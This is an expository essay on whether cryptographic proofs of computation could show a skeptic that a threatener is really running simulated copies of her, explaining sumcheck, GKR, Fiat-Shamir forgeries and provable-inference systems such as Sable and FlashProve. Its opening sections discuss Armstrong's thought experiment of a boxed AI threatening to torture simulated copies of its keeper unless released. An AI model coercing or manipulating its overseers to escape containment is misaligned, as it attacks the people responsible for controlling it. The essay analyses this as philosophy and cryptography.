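# Proving to a skeptic that you are running simulations of them: what verifiable computation can and cannot show

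## The threat and the five claims a skeptic would want proved

In a threat against simulated copies, one party (the threatener) tells another (the target) that it is running copies of her mind, whether one or millions, and will hurt them unless she does what it wants. Each copy is one run of a computer program that reproduces her mind. Philosophers and writers on AI safety have used such threats as thought experiments since at least 2004, mostly to test theories of belief and rational choice.

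The thought experiments tend to be about what the target should believe or do if the threatener is telling the truth. A skeptical target would first want to know how the threatener could prove any of it. Verifiable computation, a branch of cryptography, lets one party convince another that it ran a certain program correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys systems that already do this for large language models. Whether such a proof should change the target's mind depends on which part of the threat it covers.

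### Dave and the boxed AI

In "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI whose makers keep it "in a box", on a machine whose only outlet is a text terminal. Dave, who sits at the terminal, can release the AI but has just declined. As he is about to leave, it threatens to create several million conscious copies of him inside the machine and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. Subjective years are years as the copy would experience them, however quickly the computer simulates them.

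This threat gives Dave no reason to act if he cares little about copies of himself, so the AI adds a second step. It will start every copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replay his experiences since then. Each copy will remember walking in, refusing, and reading the threat, and the torture will begin only for those that refuse again. Then the AI asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

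The second step turns a threat against others into a threat against the person reading it. Dave cannot rule out being a copy just because nobody is hurting him, since at this point in the script nobody is hurting the copies either. The AI's statement that it *will* make copies also doesn't settle the question, because a copy would read the same words.

One commenter on the post objected that the AI can't prove to Dave that it is running simulations of him. Armstrong had asked readers to consider also the case in which Dave knows, from how its makers designed it, that the AI is trustworthy. That answers the objection, but only by assuming what a skeptic would want proved.

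### Dr. Evil and the principle of indifference

The philosopher Adam Elga had made the same assumption six years earlier in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his story, Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate's experiences match his from moment to moment. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise. Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the Force "never issues false or misleading messages". Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should surrender.

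The conclusion rests on a rule about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. Elga defines a centered world as a complete way for the world to be, plus a marked person and a marked time. Two centered worlds are *similar* if they share the same underlying world and the two marked people are in states that they could not tell apart from the inside. His principle, INDIFFERENCE, is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence (degree of belief). With one duplicate, that gives Dr. Evil a credence of 1/2 in being the duplicate. With N copies, the credence in being one of the copies is N/(N + 1), so if Dave believes the AI, his credence is less than one part in a million short of certainty.

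Elga also tried to derive the principle. In his example, researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and separately toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Al and the duplicate then wake in indistinguishable states. Elga's first premise is that the waking man should assign heads a probability of 10%. The second is that he should still assign it 10% on learning that he is Al, because the toss had no bearing on the duplication. The third premise, the contested one, is that he should also assign heads 10% on learning "either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate". The second and third premises together imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and duplicate" are equally probable. Adding the first premise gives the same equality for heads, so the man should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

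Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that the third premise assumes the conclusion. If *a* is the man's credence, on waking, that he is Al, then by Bayes' theorem his credence in heads after the new information is 0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)), which equals 10% only when *a* is 1/2. A man who woke 90% sure of being Al should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. They still think the principle is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favor either answer, and they agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Elga replied to them by email that he could take the third premise as an undefended starting point that is appealing in itself. That avoids the circularity, but it gives people who don't find the premise appealing little reason to accept it.

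Weatherson (2005) raises a deeper objection in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Weatherson argues that someone wondering whether he is a duplicate has no such reason. Symmetry requires only that he treat the two answers alike, which he can do by giving each a range such as 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson also shows that with infinitely many duplicates the principle breaks a standard law of probability, because each serial number gets probability zero even though the duplicate certainly has one. A threatener with a finite computer can ignore the second problem but not the first. A target who accepts Weatherson's ranges has no exact probability that he is a copy, but he still can't dismiss the possibility.

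Elga's INDIFFERENCE principle compares only predicaments within the same world, and this limit is the most useful thing in his paper for the skeptic. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that *all* indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, since it would oblige everyone to take seriously being a brain in a vat. A world in which the boxed AI runs several million Daves and a world in which it is bluffing are different worlds, so the principle gives no rule for dividing belief between them. Dave has to rely on ordinary evidence about the AI. A proof would have to fill that gap, which Elga's example avoids by stipulating that the Force is honest.

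### Five claims in one sentence

The threat fits in a sentence or two but contains five separate claims. Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, but could be false even if they are.

1. *A stated program ran.* The threatener's computer executed the program it names. If this is false, a terminal printed some words and nothing else happened.
2. *A stated number of copies are running.* The program may have run once, last week, and stopped. Evidence about one run tells the target nothing about a second, let alone a millionth.
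3. *The program is a faithful model of the target.* The millions of runs could be runs of a chatbot with Dave's name and turns of phrase. Several of Armstrong's readers doubted that an AI could learn enough about a man through a text terminal to rebuild him.
4. *The program is conscious.* It might give every answer Dave would give and feel nothing.
5. *Harm will follow refusal.* Once Dave has refused, torturing the copies costs computing time and gains the AI nothing, as some readers also noticed, and in 2010 others were already arguing over whether anyone should even look at a proof that it had bound itself in advance.

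Elga's stipulation grants Dr. Evil the equivalent of all five claims. (His duplicate is in a physical replica of the battlestation, so the first claim becomes "we made a duplicate".) The first four must also be true for INDIFFERENCE to apply to a simulated copy. A program that feels nothing has no subjective state, so it adds no predicament that the target might be in. The fifth claim gives the target a reason to be afraid.

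The probability that the whole threat is true is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(threat) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4)

Suppose, for illustration, that a target initially thinks there is a one in ten chance that the program ran at all, and puts the other four factors at 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The product of all five is 0.0027. If the threatener then proves the first claim beyond doubt, the first factor rises to 1 and the product rises tenfold to 0.027. No better proof of that claim could raise it further, because the other four factors multiply to 0.027.

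| Claim | Illustrative probability, given the earlier claims | Whole threat if this claim alone becomes certain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The program ran | 0.1 | 0.027 | ×10 |
| 2. The number is right | 0.9 | 0.003 | ×1.1 |
| 3. It models the target | 0.2 | 0.0135 | ×5 |
| 4. It is conscious | 0.5 | 0.0054 | ×2 |
| 5. Harm will follow | 0.3 | 0.009 | ×3.3 |

In general, a perfect proof of one claim can multiply the total by at most one over that claim's starting probability if the other factors don't change, but they might. A threatener that can produce a proof requiring a lot of computation probably has computing power to spare, which could raise the second factor. If the proof identifies a program that the target can read, and that program is a small chatbot, the third factor drops sharply. Any such effect comes from what the target infers about the threatener and its program beyond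 the statement proved, so she should count it separately.

A small product isn't enough reason for the target to refuse. If the threat is true and there are millions of copies, a target who accepts INDIFFERENCE is almost certainly one of them. On the crudest reckoning, a probability of 0.027 therefore means 27 expected years of torture out of the thousand, and 0.0027 means 2.7 years. She might also refuse even if the product is large. *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, guesses that Elga would not yield in Dr. Evil's place. The same blog had earlier proposed using this kind of threat against a rogue AI, by persuading it that it might be in a simulation whose owner would punish unfriendly behavior. One listed risk was that the AI might have a built-in goal of never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it. An agent with that goal could believe all five claims and still refuse.

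### What it means to prove a computation

Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even if filling it in took an hour. The person who hands over the grid is the *prover* and the one who checks it is the *verifier*. Proofs about computations are also much faster to check than to produce. In the systems that Xia and colleagues survey, proving one pass of a language model with 13 billion parameters over its input takes close to 15 minutes, while checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds. Checking a sudoku shows that the grid obeys the rules, but not who filled it in or why. Proofs about computations are similarly limited. As Xia and colleagues explain, a valid proof certifies the mathematical relation encoded in it, so it shows that a program was run only if that relation links the program, the input and the computation.

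The *trace* is the full record of intermediate values in one run, like a long division written out with every carry and remainder. It would be enormous for a mind-sized program, and already is for language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves runs of such models. When a model with 32 billion parameters processes a single text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), the trace has about 600 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of the machine that makes the proof. A proof has to convince the verifier that every step in the trace follows from the ones before, without requiring her to read the whole record.

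The verifier first asks for a *commitment*, which keeps the prover from changing the record halfway. It works like a prediction sealed in an envelope and handed over before the match. The digital version uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file changes the string unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The prover publishes the string now and can reveal the file later. If the file is something guessable, such as "yes" or "no", the prover must add random characters before hashing it. Otherwise the verifier can hash both words and see which string matches.

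A *nonce* is a fresh random number that the verifier picks and the prover has to build into the answer, so that an old answer can't be reused. Similarly, someone who suspects that a video call is a recording can ask the caller to hold up three fingers and touch his left ear, a request the caller could not have known beforehand. Solberg uses a nonce to fix the randomness with which the language model picks its words, so that whoever runs the model can't keep rerunning it until it produces a convenient reply.

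No proof of this kind rules out cheating absolutely. *Soundness* means that a false statement passes only with some stated, tiny probability. Suppose a woman says she can taste the difference between two colas, and a friend tosses a coin to decide which one to pour into each cup. If she is only guessing, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten cups right and about a one in a million chance of getting twenty right. For Sable, Solberg calculates an error of 2^-103, the chance of guessing 103 cups in a row, under the usual idealization that the hash function is perfectly random. With an error rate that low, the skeptic's remaining doubts should be almost entirely about the software, the assumptions and the other four claims.

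A proof is *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. The cola test has this property because the friend who poured the cups already knows the right answers. He learns from her answers that she can taste the difference, but not how she does it. Sable lacks this property, but other proof systems have it, and a threatener who wanted to keep its program secret would choose one of those. The target would then have a sound proof that some program with a certain hash had run, but she couldn't inspect the program to see whether it resembled her.

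## How a short proof can show that a long program ran: the sumcheck protocol

Rechecking a few random steps of a long record will probably miss a single falsified step, and that step can change the result by overwriting the program's answer. In a trace with 600 billion entries, a verifier who rechecks a thousand of them has about a 1 in 600 million chance of finding the false one. Proof systems avoid this problem by rewriting the computation as polynomials. A single false entry then changes the polynomials' values almost everywhere, so a check at one random point will almost certainly expose it.

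The basic tool is the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. Solberg built Sable, the system for language models described above, around it.

### Turning a program into arithmetic

Any program that runs for a fixed number of steps comes down to a circuit, which is a network of gates that each take one or two bits and put out another. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, gives the standard recipe for turning logical gates into arithmetic, a step called arithmetization. If y and z are bits:

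- y AND z becomes yz
- y OR z becomes y + z − yz
- NOT y becomes 1 − y

These formulas agree with the logical gates when the inputs are 0s and 1s. For example, 1 OR 1 becomes 1 + 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. But the formulas also accept other numbers. The OR formula gives 7 + 12 − 7 × 12 = −65 for 7 and 12, even though "7 OR 12" has no meaning in logic. The verifier will check the formulas at values like these, although the results don't directly describe the program.

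The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind is the whole numbers modulo a prime p, where you keep only the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 60 + 60 is 19 modulo 101. A finite field keeps the numbers small and gives the verifier a fixed set to draw from at random. But 11 and 112 are the same number modulo 101, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Sable's prime is about 2^31, and one kind of sum inside a language model can reach 2^30, so Solberg had to bound every quantity in the proof to show that no equation could hold modulo the prime while failing for ordinary whole numbers.

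The method works because different polynomials rarely agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power in them) agree at no more than d points. If a prover sends a wrong polynomial of degree 3, and the verifier compares it with the right one at a random point in a field of size 2^128, the chance that she misses the difference is at most 3 in 2^128. The sumcheck protocol deals with the remaining problem, which is that she doesn't have the right polynomial, and computing even one of its values may take her almost as long as running the program.

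### A sumcheck by hand

In a sumcheck, the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial g over every combination of 0s and 1s as inputs. Many useful questions have this form. For example, if g is the arithmetic version of a logical test with 40 yes-or-no inputs, it equals 1 on the combinations that pass and 0 on the rest, so the sum counts how many of the about one trillion combinations pass.

A small example is g(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3y, modulo 101. The four terms are g(0,0) = 0, g(1,0) = 2, g(0,1) = 3 and g(1,1) = 6, so the true sum is 11. Suppose the verifier can't add up four terms but can compute g at one point of her choice.

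*Round one.* The prover adds up the terms for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x as a variable, and sends the verifier the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 3. The verifier substitutes X = 0 and X = 1, gets 3 and 8, and checks that they add up to the claimed 11. She then draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 4, and computes 5 · 4 + 3 = 23. The prover must now prove a smaller claim, that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 23.

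In round two, the prover sends g(4,Y) = 8 + 7Y. The verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23, draws another random number, say 10, and gets 8 + 70 = 78.

*Final check.* She works out g(4,10) for herself. It is 8 + 40 + 30 = 78, so she accepts.

Each round halves the number of terms left to check. This saves the verifier no work when there are two variables. With 40, the verifier checks 40 short messages and evaluates g once instead of adding about a trillion terms, though the prover still has to compute the whole sum.

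Now suppose the prover claims 12. It can't send 5X + 3, because 3 and 8 don't add up to 12, so it has to send a different line.

| | True claim: 11 | False claim: 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 5X + 3 | 6X + 3 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| Value at the challenge 4 | 23 | 27 |
| Second message | 8 + 7Y | 8 + 11Y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 8 + 15 = 23 | 8 + 19 = 27 |
| Value at the challenge 10 | 78 | 118, which is 17 modulo 101 |
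| Verifier's own g(4,10) | 78: accept | 78: reject |

The cheating prover passes the checks in both rounds, and the verifier catches it only by evaluating g herself. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) work through a similar case modulo 7 to show why she can't skip this last step.

A cheating prover can succeed only if the verifier happens to draw a number at which the false polynomial and the true one agree. The lines 6X + 3 and 5X + 3 cross at X = 0, so if the verifier had drawn 0 in round one, both would have given 3. The remaining claim would then have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from there. Each round has at most one such number out of 101, so a false claim gets through with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. Thaler proves that in general this probability is at most vd/|F| for v variables, degree at most d in each, and a field with |F| elements. He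 says that fields used in practice have between 2^128 and 2^256 elements. With 40 variables, degree 3 in each, and a field of 2^128 elements, the probability is below 2^-121.

This bound holds against every prover, even a superintelligent AI, because a false claim passes only if the prover correctly guesses a number that the verifier hasn't drawn yet. The bound no longer holds if the prover can predict that number. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 4 could claim 12 and send 77X + 18. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 18 + 95 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101, and its value at 4 is 326, which is 23 modulo 101. The prover could then send the honest 8 + 7Y, and the verifier would accept a false sum.

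### From one sum to a whole program

Adi Shamir showed in the early 1990s that sumchecks could verify any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, but his prover was far too slow to be practical. It needs at least 2^(S · log T) steps to prove a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, according to MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a later lecture in the same course. Theorists had assumed that the prover, which they called Merlin, had unlimited computing power. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, presents a protocol, now called GKR after their initials, in which the honest prover's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the computation.

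GKR arranges the circuit in layers. The output is layer 0, the input is at the bottom, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer beneath. For each layer i there is a polynomial V_i that gives the value of each gate when one puts in the gate's number in binary. If a layer has two gates with values 5 and 7, its polynomial is 5 + 2X. The value of V_i at any point r is a sum over pairs of gates in the next layer down:

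V_i(r) = Σ over a, b of [ add_i(r,a,b) · (V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)) + mult_i(r,a,b) · V_{i+1}(a) · V_{i+1}(b) ]

The variables a and b run over the gates of layer i + 1, and add_i and mult_i describe the wiring. When r is the number of a gate, add_i(r,a,b) is 1 if that gate adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise. mult_i does the same for multiplication. The right-hand side is a sum over 0s and 1s, so the verifier can check it with a sumcheck. The protocol then goes as follows.

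1. The prover states the output. The verifier turns it into a polynomial, picks a random point and works out the value there.
2. The two parties run a sumcheck on the equation for layer 0. To finish it, the verifier needs V_1 at two random points. She can't compute these values, so the prover supplies them.
3. A short further exchange reduces the two claims about V_1 to a single claim, about its value at one new random point.
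4. They repeat the last two steps for each layer until the only remaining claim is about the input, which the verifier checks herself.

A prover that lies about the output must also lie about a value in layer 1 to support it, then about a value in layer 2, and so on down to the input, which the verifier knows. The lie goes undetected only if, at some step, the verifier happens to draw a random number at which the false and true values agree.

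The verifier's time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input and only with the logarithm of the number of gates, but it also grows with the depth of the circuit. Long simulations of a mind therefore take longer to verify, because each moment depends on the one before and so adds depth. A simulation that advances a millisecond at a time needs at least 60,000 layers for a minute, and about 30 trillion for the thousand years that Armstrong's AI threatened.

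A threatener would have to split the run into pieces and use recursion. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the idea in *How to prove false statements?*, the first of two blog posts from 2025. Checking a proof is a computation, so a prover can prove that it checked another proof correctly. In Green's example, a thousand servers each prove that they have verified a thousand financial transactions, and one more proof covers all million transactions. The proof for each minute of a simulation could include a check of the proof for the minute before, so the target would only have to check the last proof.

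The verifier must also evaluate add_i and mult_i, which describe the circuit's wiring, and she would save no work if she had to read the whole circuit to do so. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this for circuits regular enough that a program with very little memory could generate them. For irregular circuits, the verifier has to go through the whole circuit in advance, and she can use what she learns for only one proof.

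The differences between minds would therefore have to be supplied as data rather than built into the wiring, and there could be far too much data for the target to read. The usual solution is a *polynomial commitment*, in which the prover commits to the polynomial that represents the data, then reveals its value at the single point the verifier needs and proves that the value is correct.

### What the prover must have known

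Using commitments turns the protocol from a proof into what Thaler calls an argument. A proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against a prover who can't break the cryptography. Convincing arguments for false statements exist, but finding one should take an impractical amount of computation. Practical systems, including Sable, are arguments. This makes little difference for most users, but a target whose threatener may be a superhuman AI can trust the argument only by assuming that the AI hasn't found a way to break the commitment scheme, which she can't check.

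Many systems are also arguments *of knowledge*. In Thaler's example, Alice publishes the hash of a password and later wants to show that she is the person who published it. She has to prove that she knows the password, because a password with that hash probably exists whether or not she is that person. Cryptographers define "knows" to mean that someone who could rewind any successful prover, resetting it to an earlier state and running it again with different challenges, could extract the data from its answers.

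What the prover has to know depends on how the statement is written. Take a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in a loop. Its output is 500,000,500,000, which a prover could also get from the formula n(n + 1)/2 without running the loop. A proof that the program outputs this number would still be sound, because the program does output it. If the statement instead requires the prover to know the full trace, the prover must have all million running totals, but it could have worked out each of those by formula too. The proof then shows that somebody computed the values at some time, but not that they did so in order or by the program's own steps.

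The first of the five claims is that a program ran, so the target should insist on a statement about the full trace. Plain GKR doesn't provide one, because the prover never commits to the middle layers. The prover still has to answer questions about every layer, and for a program as complicated as a mind, it may have to compute them all to do so. That is plausible, but it's a guess about the program that the proof doesn't guarantee. Even if the proof covers the full trace, the threatener may have computed that trace last year or been given it by someone else, and can use it to make any number of proofs.

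### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

So far the verifier has had to take part by sending a random number in each round. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to make this unnecessary for protocols like sumcheck, in which the verifier sends only random numbers. The prover gets each challenge by hashing the statement and all the messages so far. In the small example, it would hash g, the claim of 11 and the line 5X + 3, and reduce the result modulo 101 to get the first challenge. For the second, it would add the line 8 + 7Y to what it hashes. A cheating prover can't choose a line to fit the challenge, because changing the line changes the challenge. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time.

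A prover working alone can also retry in private, which a live verifier would notice. Modulo 101, it would need to try about a hundred false lines before the hash produced a number that let one pass. This is one reason real systems need such tiny error rates. At Sable's error rate of 2^-103, it would need about 10^31 attempts.

That figure assumes a perfectly random hash function, which no real one can be. As Green explains, a useful random function would be a lookup table too large for anyone to store or know, while a real hash function is a short public program. Security proofs assume that everyone uses the table, but engineers use the short program instead. Since the late 1990s, theorists have constructed schemes that are secure with the table but broken with every real hash function. Engineers mostly ignored these schemes because they were so artificial that nobody would have used them.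 In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), Green calls the ideal models bogus and warns that they can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. Almost every protocol in use still relies on these models, and in most cases nothing has gone wrong.

### Valid proofs of false statements

In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) extended the problem to a protocol that people use, a standard argument that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment and the Fiat-Shamir step. For any choice of hash function, the paper shows how to construct a circuit and a false statement about its output, with a proof that the verifier will accept.

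The trick resembles the line 77X + 18, which worked because the prover knew the challenge in advance. Here the circuit contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenge the verifier will derive and choose its real output to make the true and false claims agree at that point. The prover answers honestly from then on. The challenge depends on a hash of the circuit, and writing that hash into the circuit would change the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid this circularity by giving the circuit its own hash as an input.

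They also showed that the attack can hide inside an ordinary program. For any circuit and any output a cheat wants to prove, they construct a second circuit that gives the same results as the first on every input, but for which the verifier accepts the false proof. Testing can't distinguish the two circuits, so a verifier has to examine how the program is written as well as what it computes. In other versions of the attack, the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function or the commitment scheme. One uses a general-purpose circuit that runs whatever program it receives as data. These versions are less practical because they need either extremely deep circuits or further assumptions about the cryptography.

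The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. He argues that the circumstances are still highly contrived, and that extending the result to natural ones is a separate problem. That seems right for most uses. A customer who asks for proof that a company ran a well-known model has some idea of what the program should look like, and the company would have to get the doctored version past everyone who inspects it.

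In the threat against simulated copies, the threatener writes the program and has a strong motive to write a contrived one. A program large enough to reproduce a mind would have plenty of room to hide a few thousand extra gates. Green points out that a proof that someone ran a program also covers any backdoors in it, and that the normal defense is to audit the code. The target can't do that if a zero-knowledge proof gives her only the program's hash. Green mentions a similar worry about recursive proofs, where auditors may have only the hashes of some of the programs further down.

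Khovratovich and colleagues suggest repairs that are meant to stop the circuit from computing the hash function. A designer could choose a hash that needs a deeper circuit than the proof system allows, or make the allowed circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some of the intermediate values. Banning circuits that contain the hash function isn't enough, because a general-purpose circuit can receive it as data. They know of no attack on systems with these repairs, but leave open whether such systems are secure. They note that their attack depended on GKR's prover not committing to the full trace. Sable's prover does commit to the values in the trace, so a hash computed inside the program would have to appear among those values. But Sable's challenges still come from a hash, and its error bound depends on the ideal model.

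A simpler defense is for the target to refuse the Fiat-Shamir step and send the random numbers herself. The attack then fails because a program written in advance can't contain numbers she hasn't drawn yet. Asking the threatener to include her nonce in the hash probably wouldn't work, since the program could take the nonce as an input and still predict the challenges. If she sends her own numbers, she has to take part in every round, and the record won't convince anyone else, because someone who chose the challenges first could have forged it. She also has to control how the numbers are drawn, and if she is a copy on the threatener's computer, the threatener may control that instead.

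## Proofs that a language model ran exactly as stated: Sable and FlashProve

Large language models are the nearest thing to a mind for which anyone can produce such a proof today. Two systems from 2026 produce these proofs for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They are Solberg's Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, and FlashProve, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Both are for customers who pay for a particular model and can't tell from the replies whether they are getting a cheaper one. Most of the difficulties below arise because the target of a threat, unlike these customers, doesn't know which program they want proved.

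### What a Sable proof states

A Sable proof is about a statement with five parts:

- the *weight commitment*, a hash that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which hold everything the model has learned)
- the *decoding policy*, which sets how randomly the model picks its words, how long a reply can get and which tokens end it
- the prompt
- the output
- a nonce from the client

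The statement is true if the model with those weights, given that prompt, produces exactly that output and stops where the policy requires. Because the nonce fixes the random choices, only one output is correct.

Without the stopping rule, the first part of any correct reply would also count as correct. If a copy of Dave said "I would let you out if I believed a word of this," the threatener could cut the reply after "out" and prove that the copy said "I would let you out."

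If the policy allows random choices, the threatener could also refuse to answer until the target sends a nonce that makes the copy say something that suits the threatener. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. If the target asks for that commitment and the threatener refuses, she can't switch to another provider as a customer could, and can only decide what to infer from the refusal.

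### Turning the model into whole numbers

Ordinary language models aren't exact enough for a statement like this. They use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if you add from the left, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If you add the two 4s first, you get 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A difference like that can change which word the model picks, and one different word can change the rest of the reply.

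Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. It rounds the weights to integers between −127 and 127, fixes how every later result is rounded, and looks up functions such as the exponential in tables. Sable can't prove anything about a reply from the original model, so the server has to generate its replies with the integer version.

The full trace doesn't fit in memory, so the prover goes through the model twice. It makes the proof by working backward from the output to the input, recomputing values instead of storing them, and never holds the trace of more than one layer at a time. A program with more layers would take longer but wouldn't need a much larger machine.

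Solberg's main test case is Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. On one GPU, Sable proves a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents, and one of 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without a proof. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB long, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. zkLLM, a 2024 system for models of up to 13 billion parameters, took 40 to 64 times longer than Sable per parameter and token.

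The multiple of 41 to 50 compares proving a text with reading the finished text in one pass, which is also how the prover processes it. Writing a text is much slower because each token depends on the ones before it. For a single user, Solberg's engine writes 27.5 tokens a second on the same GPU, so 4,096 tokens would take about two and a half minutes, longer than the proof takes. With 32 users at once, it writes 428.5 tokens a second in total, and proving a text takes about ten times as much GPU time as writing it. If the same ratio held for minds, the computing power used to prove one copy's words could run about ten more copies instead.

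These are Solberg's own measurements, in a company preprint. The code and the scripts behind each figure are open, so others can repeat the measurements. Solberg also tried to fool the verifier, in one test with a forged proof that relied on a number wrapping around the prime, as 112 becomes 11 modulo 101. The verifier rejected it. When Solberg removed one check on the size of a quantity, the same forgery passed, so a skeptic has to trust that nobody forgot a check like that.

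### FlashProve's larger model and narrower claim

FlashProve works with a much larger model and keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which also has public weights but can stand in for a secret model. The table's FlashProve figures come mainly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and its Sable figures from Solberg.

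| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| One proof covers, by default | a whole reply | one token |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | about 18.8 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 19 to 56 seconds on one core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
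| Proving time compared with ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times, per GPU |

The last row doesn't show that Sable is faster, because the two baselines differ. Solberg compared Sable with an engine written for the integer model, while Anthropic's team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used engine, running the ordinary model on eight GPUs.

For a threat, the important difference is how much one proof covers. According to Solberg, whose own system is a competitor, FlashProve's default policy checks only the token that the model ranks highest after a given stretch of text. Ticong describes the main benchmark the same way in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. So a threatener using the default would prove one word of a copy's reply at a time. An optional policy covers every token of a reply, apparently without any loss of speed, but it also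 accepts tokens that the model didn't rank highest. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as a shorter one, so the cut version of Dave's sentence could pass.

FlashProve does more than Sable to rule out mistakes in the mathematics. Anthropic's team wrote out the protocol's security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The team also built two verifiers, a slow one in Lean and a fast one in C++, which agreed on every test proof. Only the slow one comes with a formal guarantee, so it is the better choice for a target who isn't in a hurry. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

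The skeptic shouldn't count on a convincing proof taking too long to produce. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second, so it would take around nine seconds.

Neither system could handle a simulated brain without changes. FlashProve requires a mixture of experts, a kind of language model that uses only part of its network for each token, and Sable covers a few related designs. Solberg expects that other architectures would need new building blocks but could keep the same protocol. Someone would first have to write an exact integer version of the simulated brain.

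### The proof covers only the integer version

Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the two models' most likely next token differed at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's integer model differed from the original less often, at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of texts.

Such differences add up over a whole reply. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, a 20-token sentence would match completely only about 5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a model's own prose is more predictable to it than Wikipedia's. But Anthropic's team ran into the same problem. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies written with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A company that honestly served those replies could not have proved them under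 a policy that requires the first choice every time.

Most of these differences don't make the model less capable. In Solberg's tests of two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored at most 1.7 points below the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school math problems. However, one model's style changed. The original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 math answers in a step-by-step style, and the integer version began 527 that way. A simulated person converted to integers might likewise keep her knowledge but lose some of her habits.

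A threatener can avoid any mismatch between the proof and the copy by running only the integer version. It then has to convince the target that the integer version, rather than the better simulation it started from, resembles her, and the proof doesn't help with that.

A provider can instead prove the floating-point run itself. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, objects that the integer surrogate "is not what runs" on a company's servers. Song has the provider commit to a record of the ordinary run and then prove a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also use samples to avoid computing a full proof. Like any spot check of a trace, sampling can easily miss a small change.

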